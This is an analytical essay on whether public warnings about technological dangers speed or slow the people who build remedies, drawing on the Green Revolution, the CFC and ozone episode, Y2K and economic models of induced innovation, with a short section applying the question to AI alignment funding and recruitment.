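# Does Warning About a Technological Risk Help or Hinder Those Who Solve It?

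## What the question asks and why it is hard to answer

The people who warn of a danger are often not the people who remove it. In the twentieth century, biologists predicted that the world would run out of food while plant breeders were producing better wheat. University chemists found that a common refrigerant would damage the ozone layer, and industrial chemists then had to find a replacement. Writers on environmental policy, and lately on artificial intelligence, disagree about whether such warnings help the people developing solutions. Some say warnings attract money, talent and political attention to people who can solve the problem. Others say they scare off investors and recruits, or usually come after the useful work has begun.

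Both sides cite the famine forecasts of the 1960s. In his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. India seemed the most likely place for this to happen. But India had already begun distributing wheat varieties bred by Norman Borlaug, a plant biologist at the Rockefeller Foundation, in 1967, according to The Conversation's *The Green Revolution is a warning, not a blueprint*. The mass starvation did not happen, and Borlaug received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970.

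These dates show that Ehrlich's book did not produce Borlaug's wheat, but warnings may still have played a part, because other writers had been forecasting famine since the 1940s and the book may have helped the wheat to spread afterwards. People still argue about the episode. Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026 (Stanford, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026), and in November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026) objected that the tribute covered his most influential book in a single paragraph and put quotation marks around "failed predictions".

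### Finding, forecast and campaign

A warning is a public claim that a technology or trend will cause serious harm unless something changes. Warnings differ a good deal in what they offer someone trying to solve the problem.

The ozone case contains two kinds of warning, only months apart. The first was a scientific finding of harm. In January 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland submitted a paper to *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, release chlorine there and destroy ozone. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) recounts that Rowland gave a press conference in September, and that alarming newspaper reports, interviews and testimony to Congress followed. By then the finding had turned into something closer to a campaign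 for action.

A dated forecast is another kind of warning. Anyone can check it, but a miss discredits even the sound parts of the reasoning. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) recounts how a group of scientists worried about overpopulation named that exact day, which has now passed. Ehrlich's book was both a forecast and a campaign, since he named a decade and demanded population control.

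Much of the disagreement about warnings comes from failing to distinguish findings from forecasts and campaigns. Hardly anyone denies that findings help solvers, because an engineer cannot remove a harm that nobody has noticed. Industrial chemists learned from Molina and Rowland's paper which property of the gas caused the trouble. A press conference may change how much customers, employers and legislators want a substitute, but it adds nothing to the chemistry. The remaining dispute is therefore about forecasts and campaigns, and whether public fear of a danger that specialists already know about brings a remedy sooner.

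In this report, alarm means the public or official fear that a warning produces, as distinct from the warning itself. A weak warning may cause more alarm than a sound one. Schummer complains that alarmism has become a standard way for scientists' publicity offices to attract funding, and that serious warnings may go unheard as a result. If so, the alarm one group causes makes every other group's warnings less likely to be heard, and a study of any single warning would miss this effect.

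### What would count as help

Once people take a danger seriously, they can respond in two broad ways, with a technical remedy or a restriction. A technical remedy is a new method, material or design that removes or reduces the harm, such as a substitute for CFCs. Solvers are the researchers, engineers and organisations that build these remedies. A restriction limits an activity, for example through a ban, cap, moratorium or pause. The two responses often interact, because a ban on one product creates a market for its replacement. Economists use the term induced innovation for invention redirected by changes in prices, regulation or expected demand.

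Help to solvers should be measurable as more money for technical remedies, more and better people working on them, and fewer years until a remedy works and until most users adopt it. The quality of the people is harder to measure, though their earlier publications and jobs give some indication. One of these measures can improve without the others. A large new budget may only raise the salaries of the few people who already know how to do the work, and a remedy may go unused for years because the old product is cheaper.

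None of this is the same as asking whether a warning was good for society. Many people stopped buying CFC spray cans and went back to pump sprays before any law required it, Schummer notes. The warning cut emissions in those households without help from a single inventor. (Substitute propellants came soon afterwards, and some of them turned out to deplete ozone as well.)

A warning can also help solvers without being worth what it costs. Many twentieth-century computer systems stored the year as two digits and might fail when 1999 gave way to 2000, a fault known as the Y2K bug. Governments and companies paid for repairs, at a worldwide cost estimated at about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged most of this spending unproductive or at least misdirected. If Quiggin is right, the warning greatly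 helped solvers, who got money, staff and a fixed deadline, but was a poor bargain for those who paid. A rise in funding can therefore show whether solvers gained from a warning, but not whether the warning was worth giving.

### Prophecies that defeat themselves

When people act on a warning and the harm does not arrive, the outcome is hard to interpret. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) explained why in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the week it is insolvent. Merton argued that predictions about human affairs become part of the situation they describe, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

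In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy". It is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy, a forecast that fails because people acted on it. Merton considered it important but outside his subject, yet it is the central difficulty in studying warnings. Let H(1) be the harm that occurs with the warning, and H(0) the harm that would have occurred without it. The effect of the warning is the difference, H(0) − H(1). After an averted disaster, we can see that H(1) is small, but we can never observe H(0), the counterfactual. A warning that saved millions and a warning about a danger that never existed therefore leave the same visible record, since in both cases the forecast disaster doesn't happen.

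Measuring whether a warning sped up a remedy has the same problem. If solvers took T(1) years to produce the remedy after the warning and would have taken T(0) years without it, the warning shortened their work by T(0) − T(1) years. But T(0) cannot be observed, because the warning was given.

Defenders of warnings have long resented how this makes them look. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas thought it deeply unjust to mock alarmists afterwards because things had turned out tolerably. *The last word on Y2K*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000), makes the point with a fable. A medieval town hears that the year 1000 will bring rats, hires rat preventers at great expense, sees no rats, and then complains to the preventers about the bill.

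In the fable, however, frauds would give the town the same answer as honest rat preventers, and the town could not tell them apart by looking for rats. Jonas's defence of a good warning holds only if some evidence besides the absence of disaster supports the warning.

### Three readings of an averted disaster

People tend to explain a disaster that did not happen in one of three ways. The explanations differ on how much harm would have occurred if nobody had built a remedy, and on whether solvers would have built one if nobody had raised the alarm.

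| Reading | Had there been no remedy | Had there been no warning | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning caused the remedy | Serious harm | No remedy, or a much later one | Solvers' budgets, hiring or plans change after the warning, and their papers from the time give it as the reason |
| The remedy came anyway | Serious harm | The same remedy at about the same time | Solvers were already at work, or moved just as fast where few people had heard the warning |
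| The danger was never as large as claimed | Little harm | Little harm | Places that did little to prepare came through as well as places that did a lot |

In the case of Y2K, more than one of these has defenders. *Y2K Aftermath*, the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, was subtitled "Crisis Averted" and credited preparations for the smooth outcome in the United States. But it also called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". One explanation it offered was that the committee had lacked good information about how far other countries depended on computers and how well they had prepared. If so, the most useful comparison, between countries that spent heavily and countries that did not, rested on poor data.

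What people concluded about Y2K seems to have depended on their position at the time. In *Y2K*, a later essay, Quiggin writes that programmers in large organisations remembered a huge and wholly successful repair, while small businesses waited for faults and fixed them as they came. He adds that sceptics like himself felt vindicated but got no credit, and that the public remembered the affair as another false alarm. He found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the size of the problem or on the merits of different responses to it.

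The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. applies the third reading to famine in *The global population crisis that never was*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argues that no global famine occurred because no global crisis had existed, so neither Ehrlich nor Borlaug averted one. The third reading does not by itself settle whether warnings help or hinder solvers, because an exaggerated danger can still draw people to work on it, as Y2K did.

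How often is the third reading correct? In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators acted against a risk that was not real. They counted a case as a false alarm only if an authority had imposed some measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions, including the US swine flu programme of 1976 and the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the 88 were real risks. In another third the science was still unsettled, and much of the remainder were alarms on which no regulator had acted.

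Hansen and Tickner's count shows that critics cry "false alarm" too readily, but it does not fully support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cases that remain unsettled do not show that the warnings were right. Their test also does not detect exaggeration. They class acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged certain sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, although most forests were not known to have suffered. A warning can be right that a danger exists but far off about its size, and the size may be what matters for money and recruitment.

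### Which cases survive, and who tells them

The cases people cite in this debate are a poor sample. Campaigners cite ozone because governments acted and the policy worked. Schummer, who admires Molina and Rowland, calls the political response unique in world history, which is a reason to be careful about treating it as a model. Other collections have the opposite bias. In every case in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's series on early warnings, a warning existed but nobody took preventive action. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

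Both sorts of collection leave out the dull cases: warnings that few people heeded and that came to nothing, and remedies that engineers produced without public fear prompting them. A fair estimate of how warnings affect solvers would need to include them. If remedies appear about as often without public alarm as with it, famous successes are weak evidence that warnings help.

The people who write the history of these episodes often took part in them. In Rice Today's *Bitter harvest from a noble cause*, a crop scientist passes on what an older colleague of Borlaug's told him about the breeders who worked in farmers' fields in the 1950s and 1960s. They shared, he writes, "a fire in the belly" to make a mockery of the doomsday predictions in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *Famine 1975* (1967). The story appears to be evidence that warnings motivate solvers, but neither book existed in the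 1950s. The breeders may have had older forecasts in mind, or those recalling the period may have added the books in hindsight.

People who gave warnings also have an interest in how events are remembered. Pielke argues that the story that science averted a famine suited politicians who had predicted a food crisis, scientists who wanted more access to government, and environmentalists who already believed that resources were running short. A letter or a budget line from before the outcome was known is better evidence than any of these recollections.

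### Artificial intelligence, and the evidence available

People now have the same argument about AI. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and the people who do it are the solvers in this case. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety. AI risk advocacy means public or political efforts to persuade others that advanced AI is dangerous and to win action on it. Advocates may seek more alignment research, restrictions such as a pause in development, or both. A warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful may also attract people and money to capabilities research, a complication with no close parallel in the history of wheat or CFCs. Because the worst predicted harms lie in the future, nobody can yet use outcomes to choose among the three readings, but funding, recruitment and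 the pace of technical work can be measured now.

Each kind of evidence on this question has its own weakness. Theories from economics and sociology give reasons to expect alarm to help or to hinder, but usually no estimate of how much. Historical records can rule out a warning as the cause of a remedy that came before it, but they seldom show what would have happened without the warning. The successes are also better known, and studying cases in which alarm led to a restriction or a retreat from research helps correct for that. Economists can use counts of patents and scientific papers to compare many firms over the years before and after a regulation, though these counts measure the response to the regulation much better than the response to the fear that preceded it. Psychologists who randomly assign alarming or hopeful messages can be confident about cause and effect, but they usually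 measure the feelings and intentions of ordinary volunteers, not the career choices of engineers. The record of AI risk advocacy is the most direct evidence on AI, but also the hardest to interpret, because the warnings grew louder in the same years that the technology was improving fast enough to attract money and researchers on its own.

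## What economic and sociological theory predicts

Economists have studied what makes firms invent, and political scientists have studied how public concern rises and fades. Few of them were asking whether warnings help the people who solve a problem, but their theories suggest several ways in which alarm could bring a technical remedy sooner and several in which it could delay one. Each of these effects depends on conditions that hold only in some cases.

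### When a firm will pay for a substitute

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks proposed that when an input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise, for instance, firms want labour-saving machines. This was the original form of the theory of induced innovation. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes how later economists revived the idea as "directed technical change" and added the effects of regulation and market size. In their models, an environmental rule works like a price rise because it makes the harmful product more expensive to keep using, so firms look for alternatives.

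Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, distinguished two forces. The price effect draws inventors towards saving inputs that are scarce and therefore expensive. The market size effect draws them towards improving inputs that are already abundant, because those improvements will find more buyers. The strength of each force depends on how easily one input can replace another. The market size effect often works against solvers, since a harmful product in wide use has many customers and its substitute has hardly any. A ban reverses this by moving the harmful product's customers to the substitute.

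A simple rule describes the choice an individual firm faces. Let p be the probability that a market for the substitute will exist, V what the firm would earn from that market, and C the cost of the research. A firm that cares only about average profit develops the substitute if

p × V > C

or, dividing both sides by V, if p is greater than C/V.

Suppose the research costs 100 and a lasting ban would create a market worth 400. The firm then starts work only if it puts the probability of such a ban, p, above 0.25. At p = 0.05, its expected earnings are 20, so it stays out. If a campaign of press conferences and newspaper stories persuades its managers that a ban is three times as likely as they had thought, p rises to 0.15 and expected earnings rise to 60, which is still less than the research costs. If the government then passes a ban that managers believe will last, p might rise to 0.9 and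 expected earnings to 360, and the firm begins the research. The campaign would have looked very successful in opinion polls, even though the firm did not change its research budget until the ban passed.

The outcome depends on the firm's starting value of p. A campaign that raised p by the same ten points, but from 0.20 to 0.30, would have been enough by itself. Some remedies are also so cheap that almost any pressure is enough. In the 1970s DuPont, the chemical company, removed CFCs from its spray products because it was worried about its public image, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols. Dugoua points out that these steps needed little research because pump-action sprays already existed, and finds few patents on CFC substitutes from those years.

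A warning may change C and V as well as p. A scientific finding such as Molina and Rowland's makes research cheaper. If C falls from 100 to 50, the firm needs a p of only 0.125, so the campaign that raised p to 0.15 now succeeds. The finding and the campaign can therefore be enough together even if neither would be alone. Frightened customers who will pay more for a safe product raise V, which has a similar effect.

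The rule also ignores that firms can usually begin small. Suppose the firm can spend 4 now on a preliminary study and the remaining 96 only once it knows there will be a market. Suppose also that without the study it would enter too late to earn anything. It will pay for the study if p × (400 − 96) > 4, or p is above about 0.013. A small chance of a ban can therefore be enough for a firm to start work on a substitute, though not to finish it. Historians who find that a company was "working on" a substitute before any law required it need to ask how much it was spending.

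Alarm can still lead to a ban. Legislators seldom outlaw a profitable product unless somebody demands it, so alarm may affect firms later, through the law. For the law to influence firms, they must also expect it to be enforced. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined, and Dugoua argues that this convinced firms that CFCs would become steadily more expensive to use.

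Models by the economist Scott Barrett pose a difficulty for this account. They imply that countries sign environmental treaties only when complying is cheap, so the remedy would come before the rule. Dugoua answers that governments need only expect compliance to be affordable. A modest but binding target makes firms do research, which lowers the cost of deeper cuts and allows governments to agree to them. The 1987 treaty required a 50 per cent cut by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced this with a complete ban. If Dugoua is right, campaigners who hold out for a strict rule may help solvers less than those who accept a weak but credible one.

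All of this applies to firms that hope to sell something. Governments and charities can pay researchers without waiting for a market, and alarm may directly prompt them to do so. Dugoua knew of no grant or subsidy programme for CFC substitutes, so the incentive to develop them had to come from the expected market.

### More money for the same people

Most spending on research and development goes on salaries. If the supply of researchers is inelastic, so that higher pay attracts few extra people, a larger budget may do little except raise salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on pay in the United States and found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, above all in specialties tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates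 of how well such spending works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that each 10 per cent rise in pay increases the number of researchers in a field by about 2.5 per cent, and that pay takes up the whole budget. If an alarmed government doubles the budget, salaries rise by about 74 per cent and the number of researchers by about 15 per cent, so news reports that treat spending as a measure of effort would greatly overstate the increase.

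The higher wages also hurt employers who received no federal support. This is an example of crowding out, in which one activity loses money, people or attention because another gains them. *Rerouting the pork barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers without federal support, which had to pay their electrical engineers more because government projects were bidding for the same people. Similarly, when alarm about a risk brings funding to one team of solvers, that team can draw staff away from another.

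Over ten or twenty years, better pay should persuade more students to train. Economists have long argued over the question in the title of Romer (2001), *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. Evidence from energy suggests that newcomers are slow to respond. Dugoua and Gerarden (2025), in *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, used changes in the price of natural gas to study who invents more "clean" electricity technology when the incentive grows. They found that most of the response came from inventors who were already working on it.

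Fear can recruit researchers who don't ask for more money, which a grant cannot do. A chemist who becomes convinced that ozone loss will cause cancers may change fields at the same salary or a lower one. This adds researchers without bidding up pay, and it is probably the best theoretical argument that alarm itself, and not only the law or budget that follows it, helps solvers.

How much these recruits contribute is less certain. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) is an anonymous review of a study which found that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their earlier subjects. The reviewer praises the data but notes other possible explanations, including changes in what journals prefer to publish. Even if changing subjects does reduce impact, a newcomer's weak contribution still helps unless it hinders other work.

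Warning about a risk is most likely to hinder those working on it where nobody can easily tell good work from bad. Clinical trials eventually expose a cancer drug that does not work, however many mediocre laboratories are studying it. In a field without such a test, inexperienced researchers drawn in by the warning may come to outnumber the experienced, review one another's papers and direct grants towards more of the same. This would take a large influx of such researchers, because a few poor papers do little harm as long as able researchers can find one another and get paid.

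### Competing remedies

Fear of a single risk can raise money for competing remedies. Alarm about climate change increases interest in both cleaner energy and geoengineering, which is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight. If both draw on one fixed budget, funding one leaves less for the other. Even with separate budgets, progress on one remedy can make the other less valuable.

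*Mirage on the Horizon* (Acemoglu and Rafey, 2018) models this second possibility. Energy producers decide whether to switch to cleaner technology, and a well-meaning government sets a carbon tax but cannot commit to future rates. If geoengineering improves, existing carbon does less damage, so the government will later choose a lower tax. Producers foresee this and invest less in clean technology now. Under some conditions, better geoengineering leaves both the environment and total welfare worse off. In the earlier example, if producers expect the tax and therefore V to fall by half, from 400 to 200, the probability they need before investing doubles to 0.5.

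Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people who have cover may take less care. The effect in the model depends on the government's inability to commit to a high tax. If producers trusted the government to keep the tax high, progress in geoengineering would give them no reason to hold back. In *Geoengineering*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner warns against calling every disappointing side effect moral hazard. Drivers of more efficient cars, for example, may drive further simply because each mile costs less, not because they feel that someone else will deal with the emissions.

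People who favour a restriction may go on to oppose research into a remedy, or at least discussion of it, arguing that it gives politicians an excuse. In an opinion article in The Jordan Times, Acemoglu objected to Bill Gates's suggestion that solar and wind power would not be enough even with a carbon tax. He argued that such scepticism would appeal to politicians unwilling to disrupt coal communities. Acemoglu was also defending technical remedies, since he expected a good deal from solar, wind and energy storage.

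Whether opposition of this kind makes sense depends on how much the research would reduce the chance of a restriction. Suppose a carbon tax has a 50 per cent chance of passing and would solve the problem, and a remedy has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving it if researchers pursue it. If the research lowers the tax's chances to 40 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58, which is better than the original 50 per cent, so the research is worth having. If it lowers them to 20 per cent, the combined chance is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44, and the opponents are right. The break-even point is about 29 per cent. If a restriction was never likely to pass, there is almost no reason to oppose a remedy, because the research can reduce the restriction's chances only slightly.

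### Stigma and lost credibility

Solvers often work for the organisations that created the hazard, because those organisations have the expertise. The chemists who replaced CFCs included employees of companies that made them, and many alignment researchers work at AI companies. Courtesy stigma is the sociological term for disapproval that spreads from a person or group to their associates. An engineer making a dangerous technology safer may face it if outsiders cannot or do not distinguish that work from the rest of the industry. Stigma would raise C, because employers would have to pay more to recruit, and lower p, because a public that rejects the whole industry may reject its safer products too.

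Nuclear power is the obvious candidate for a case where warnings hindered the people making a technology safer. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, list the worldwide fall in nuclear investment in the 1990s, after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, among history's technological reversals. A company that sells no reactors has no use for a safer design. But Chernobyl was an accident, not a warning, and investors may also have been responding to costs or regulation. The episode therefore shows only that an industry can shrink, along with its safety engineers. Stigma may even help solvers, since young researchers who are ashamed of an industry's harmful product might be keen to join the team replacing it.

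False alarms harm solvers less directly, by making the next warning less believable. Even a rational listener who does not know whether a scientist is reliable or alarmist will trust that scientist less after a failed forecast. Suppose that 80 per cent of the disasters forecast by a reliable scientist happen, compared with 10 per cent of those forecast by an alarmist, and that the listener thinks the two types equally likely. The listener should then give the first forecast a 45 per cent chance of coming true. If it does not, the probability that the scientist is reliable falls from 50 to about 18 per cent, and the listener should give the next forecast only about a 23 per cent chance, roughly half that of the first.

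The calculation assumes that nobody acted on the warning. If listeners believe that a repair prevented the disaster, as many programmers believed about Y2K, its absence gives them no reason to doubt the forecaster. Forecasters therefore lose the most credibility when the public cannot see the solvers' work. They may also lose credibility because of someone else's forecast, if listeners treat all scientists or all environmentalists as one group.

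The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, lead author of the 1972 warning *The Limits to Growth*, blamed journalists for much of this. She wrote that they seek out extremists and print screaming headlines, then, when everyone is frightened enough, find doubters and write about the movement's disarray. If she was right, a careful warning can lose credibility because reporters exaggerated it, even when the warning itself has not proved wrong. But this was her opinion, and because she had written warnings herself, she had reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that some of them were wrong.

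### Fading attention

Public interest may also fade before the remedy is ready, even if people still believe in the danger. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first, a problem worries some experts but not the public. The public then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Next, people realise how much real progress would cost. Interest gradually declines, and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage once other concerns have replaced it. Downs thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed than afterwards. If so, public alarm will often begin when things are already improving, and observers may credit it with work that started earlier.

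American polls fit part of this. When the Harris firm asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted politicians to deal with, mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970, according to "Environment an enduring concern", an article in *Resources*. The article attributes the drop to the rise of other issues and says such answers tend to follow the news, which had given the environment little prominence since 1972. People may therefore have cared about pollution as much as before, even though it ranked lower among their concerns. Meadows, however, recalled the hype after the first Earth Day in 1970 as lasting almost a decade.

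It matters a great deal to solvers whether governments create lasting organisations before public interest fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, observed that Downs had relied on his own impressions and had left it unclear whether governments act before people lose interest. If governments do act in time, they create an agency with staff and a budget, which remains after news coverage declines. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards.

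This suggests that a burst of alarm may have lasting effects, but the evidence is indirect, because replacing one office with another counts as activity even if researchers get no more money. The environment, Downs's example, was not among the five because its peak came in the 1970s, at the end of the data. Fading attention should hurt solvers most when the remedy takes longer to develop than the alarm lasts and no law, agency or endowment maintains the funding.

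### Advertising the hazard

A warning that a technology will soon be powerful enough to overturn economies or win wars also promotes the technology, and it may be more persuasive than an ordinary sales pitch because the people giving it would prefer to be wrong.

The investment rule applies to builders of a hazard as well as solvers. An investor who thinks a technology has a 10 per cent chance of working, at a cost of 100 and with a possible return of 400, will not pay for it. If alarmed experts convince the investor that the chance is 30 per cent, the investment becomes attractive. A warning can have this effect only if the danger and the benefit come from the same property of the technology, and if investors or recruits learn something new from the warning. Advanced AI meets the first condition, and some founders of AI companies had worried about its dangers beforehand. The second condition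 is harder to establish, because investors and recruits can learn more about a technology's promise from a working product than from any warning.

Where warnings do attract builders, competition for workers can hurt solvers. Well-funded builders will bid for the same engineers, as government projects did in Goolsbee's example, and make safety work more expensive. But a growing industry also trains people who may later move to safety, and it may hire solvers itself.

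### Traces in budgets, careers and patents

These mechanisms would leave different evidence behind, although several would look alike in any one kind of record.

| Mechanism | Budgets | Careers | Patents and papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced innovation | Firms spend little during the alarm and much more once they expect a binding rule | Firms reassign their own staff to the substitute | Patents on substitutes climb for several years after the rule |
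| Inelastic supply of researchers | Spending rises, mostly on pay | The same people earn more | Output grows much less than spending |
| Recruitment by fear | Little change at first | Newcomers arrive without a rise in pay | More papers, perhaps with less impact per author |
| Moral hazard between remedies | Investment in one remedy falls as the other advances | Researchers move to the favoured remedy | Patents shift from one remedy to the other |
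| Opposition to a remedy | Funders withdraw after campaigns against the research | Researchers leave the subject or avoid it | Planned experiments never reach publication |
| Stigma by association | Investment falls across the industry, safety work included | Fewer applicants, even for safety jobs | Safety patents fall along with the rest |
| Loss of credibility | A later warning, equally well supported, raises less money | Fewer people change fields than after the earlier warning | A smaller response to each new warning |
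| Fading attention | Grants rise and fall with news coverage | Many researchers leave within a few years | A burst of papers with little follow-up |
| Attraction to the hazard | Money for the hazardous technology grows after the warning | Founders and recruits cite the warning as a reason for joining | Work on the hazard grows faster than work on the remedy |

Timing can help distinguish some of these explanations. Dugoua reasons that if firms had already invented a substitute and were keeping it secret, they would rush to patent it as soon as a rule created the market, and the number of patents would jump once. New research would raise it gradually. Timing could also help test for attraction to the hazard, since money that arrives after a prominent warning but before any new demonstration of what the technology can do is better evidence for attraction than money that arrives after both.

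## Historical records: famine warnings and the Green Revolution

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, along with the fertiliser and irrigation they needed. It did not begin as a response to the post-war bestsellers about overpopulation, because Norman Borlaug was crossing wheat in Mexico by 1945. The first of those books came out in 1948, and Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* in 1968. Over the next two decades, getting from a breeding programme in Mexico to a harvest in India required people to fund more research, take it to Asia and change the farm policies that stood in its way. Fear of famine influenced some of those decisions.

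| Date | Warnings and alarm | Food production |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | – | The Rockefeller Foundation opens a crop research programme in Mexico |
| 1948 | The ecologist William Vogt and the palaeontologist Fairfield Osborn publish bestsellers on overpopulation | Mexico grows enough maize for its own needs |
| 1951 | A Rockefeller Foundation memorandum links hunger, population and communism | – |
| 1956 | Alarm has faded since the late 1940s | The Foundation begins a programme in India |
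| 1964 | Alarm is high again | India's new food minister proposes higher farm prices and new seeds |
| 1965 | An American official forecasts a huge shortfall in India's harvest | India and the United States agree on farm reforms |
| 1967 | William and Paul Paddock publish *Famine 1975!* | India's harvest recovers to a record level |
| 1968 | Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb* in May | In March the head of the US aid agency hails a "Green Revolution" |
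| 1971 | – | Donors found CGIAR, a network of crop research centres |

### Mexico before the bestsellers

John Ferrell, a health official at the Rockefeller Foundation, lobbied its leaders for a Mexican farm programme throughout the 1930s without success. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the Foundation's papers, they changed their minds because of war and diplomacy. The Second World War closed the Foundation's projects in Europe and Asia, so it had staff and money to use elsewhere. Mexico's new president wanted to modernise farming, and the Roosevelt administration wanted Mexico as an ally. Henry Wallace, the US vice-president and a corn breeder himself, told the Foundation's president, Raymond Fosdick, that nothing would help Mexico more than higher yields of corn and beans. In 1941 three professors of agriculture toured Mexico for two months, and the programme opened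 two years later.

None of these reasons is a forecast of famine. But Fosdick had long worried about population. In 1924, as a Foundation trustee and the Rockefeller family's lawyer, he called it "one of the great perils of the future" in a letter to John D. Rockefeller Jr. He predicted a bitter scramble for food and recommended funding research into contraception. Rockefeller gave the money anonymously. Fosdick's earlier fear may have made him more willing to listen to Wallace, although there is no sign that it was decisive.

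Stem rust, a fungus, could destroy whole fields of wheat just before harvest, and the foreign varieties that resisted it ripened too late. Borlaug began carrying seed between two parts of Mexico with different growing seasons so that he could raise two generations a year, which halved the time needed to develop a variety. Growing wheat in both places also selected plants that did well in more than one climate, which mattered later when other countries wanted the seed.

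Nitrogen fertiliser raised yields, but only up to a point. Traditional wheat that is well fertilised grows a heavy head on a tall, thin stalk, and wind or rain knocks it over. Much of the grain rots or cannot be harvested, so extra fertiliser can reduce the crop. Borlaug crossed his plants with Norin, a short-strawed wheat of Japanese origin that he obtained from the United States. A short stalk holds up a heavy head, and a dwarf plant puts more of its growth into grain instead of straw. Farmers could now apply much more fertiliser without the crop falling over. But the new seeds had a much smaller advantage without fertiliser and water, so any country that wanted the full benefit had to pay for those too.

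### Weaver's memorandum

Fear of famine had a clearer influence on the programme's expansion. In *The Return of Malthus*, Linnér (2003), a Swedish historian of environmental debates, finds two peaks of post-war alarm about population and food. The first came in the late 1940s, when Vogt published *Road to Survival* and Osborn published *Our Plundered Planet*. Both books revived the argument of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who wrote in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. The second ran from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s. Pielke and Linnér find that population growth was not the main motive for the Foundation's early farm work, but that Malthusian arguments directly motivated that work from the late 1940s.

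In June 1951 Warren Weaver, who directed the Foundation's natural sciences division, set out the case in a memorandum, "The World Food Problem, Agriculture and the Rockefeller Foundation". He counted hunger and the "pressures of expanding and demanding population" among the great enemies of human welfare. He also worried that people with nothing to lose would embrace new political ideologies, by which he meant communism. Mao Zedong had taken power in China two years earlier, and American officials feared that India might be next. Perkins (1990), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the green revolution, 1941–1956*, concludes that the Foundation's scientists saw rapid population growth as the main source of both hunger and communist subversion. The Foundation's Indian programme began in 1956.

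Weaver wrote before anyone knew the outcome, but he was also an official arguing for his own division's work. The Foundation had other reasons to expand, including its success in Mexico and the complaint that its health campaigns had saved people from disease only to let them starve. The memorandum shows that in 1951 fear of overpopulation was a respectable argument for spending money on crops, but not that the Foundation would have stayed out of India without that fear.

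The work also continued after the alarm faded. Linnér describes the 1950s as fairly optimistic, with modest gains in food per person and critics accusing the UN's food agency of exaggeration. Yet the Foundation opened programmes in Colombia in 1950, Chile in 1955 and India in 1956. By then it had a permanent agricultural staff, whose work did not depend on public alarm.

Vogt and Osborn, whose books had been published by the 1950s, may also be the doomsayers whom Borlaug's fellow breeders reportedly wanted to prove wrong. Some of the solvers shared the doomsayers' fear. George Harrar, who had run the Mexican programme and later became the Foundation's president, wrote in 1967 that probably no problem in the world was more threatening than uncontrolled population growth.

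### Contraception, health and wheat

The same fear also led to funding for a rival remedy, birth control. John D. Rockefeller 3rd, whose father had received Fosdick's letter, wanted the Rockefeller Foundation to work on it, but the trustees would not. The Rockefeller Archive Center explains that agriculture "provoked far less controversy". Contraception divided Americans, and many foreign governments thought population programmes culturally unsuitable or even imperialistic. Rockefeller therefore organised a conference in June 1952 and founded the Population Council that November, largely with his own money. The Ford Foundation and another family fund also contributed. The Rockefeller Foundation's trustees did not give population work significant funding until 1963.

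In this case, contraception's bad reputation probably helped wheat breeding, because a trustee who was alarmed about population growth but nervous about contraception could vote to fund wheat breeding instead. There is little sign that the Population Council diverted money from the plant breeders, since its main backer had already failed to get that money from the Foundation.

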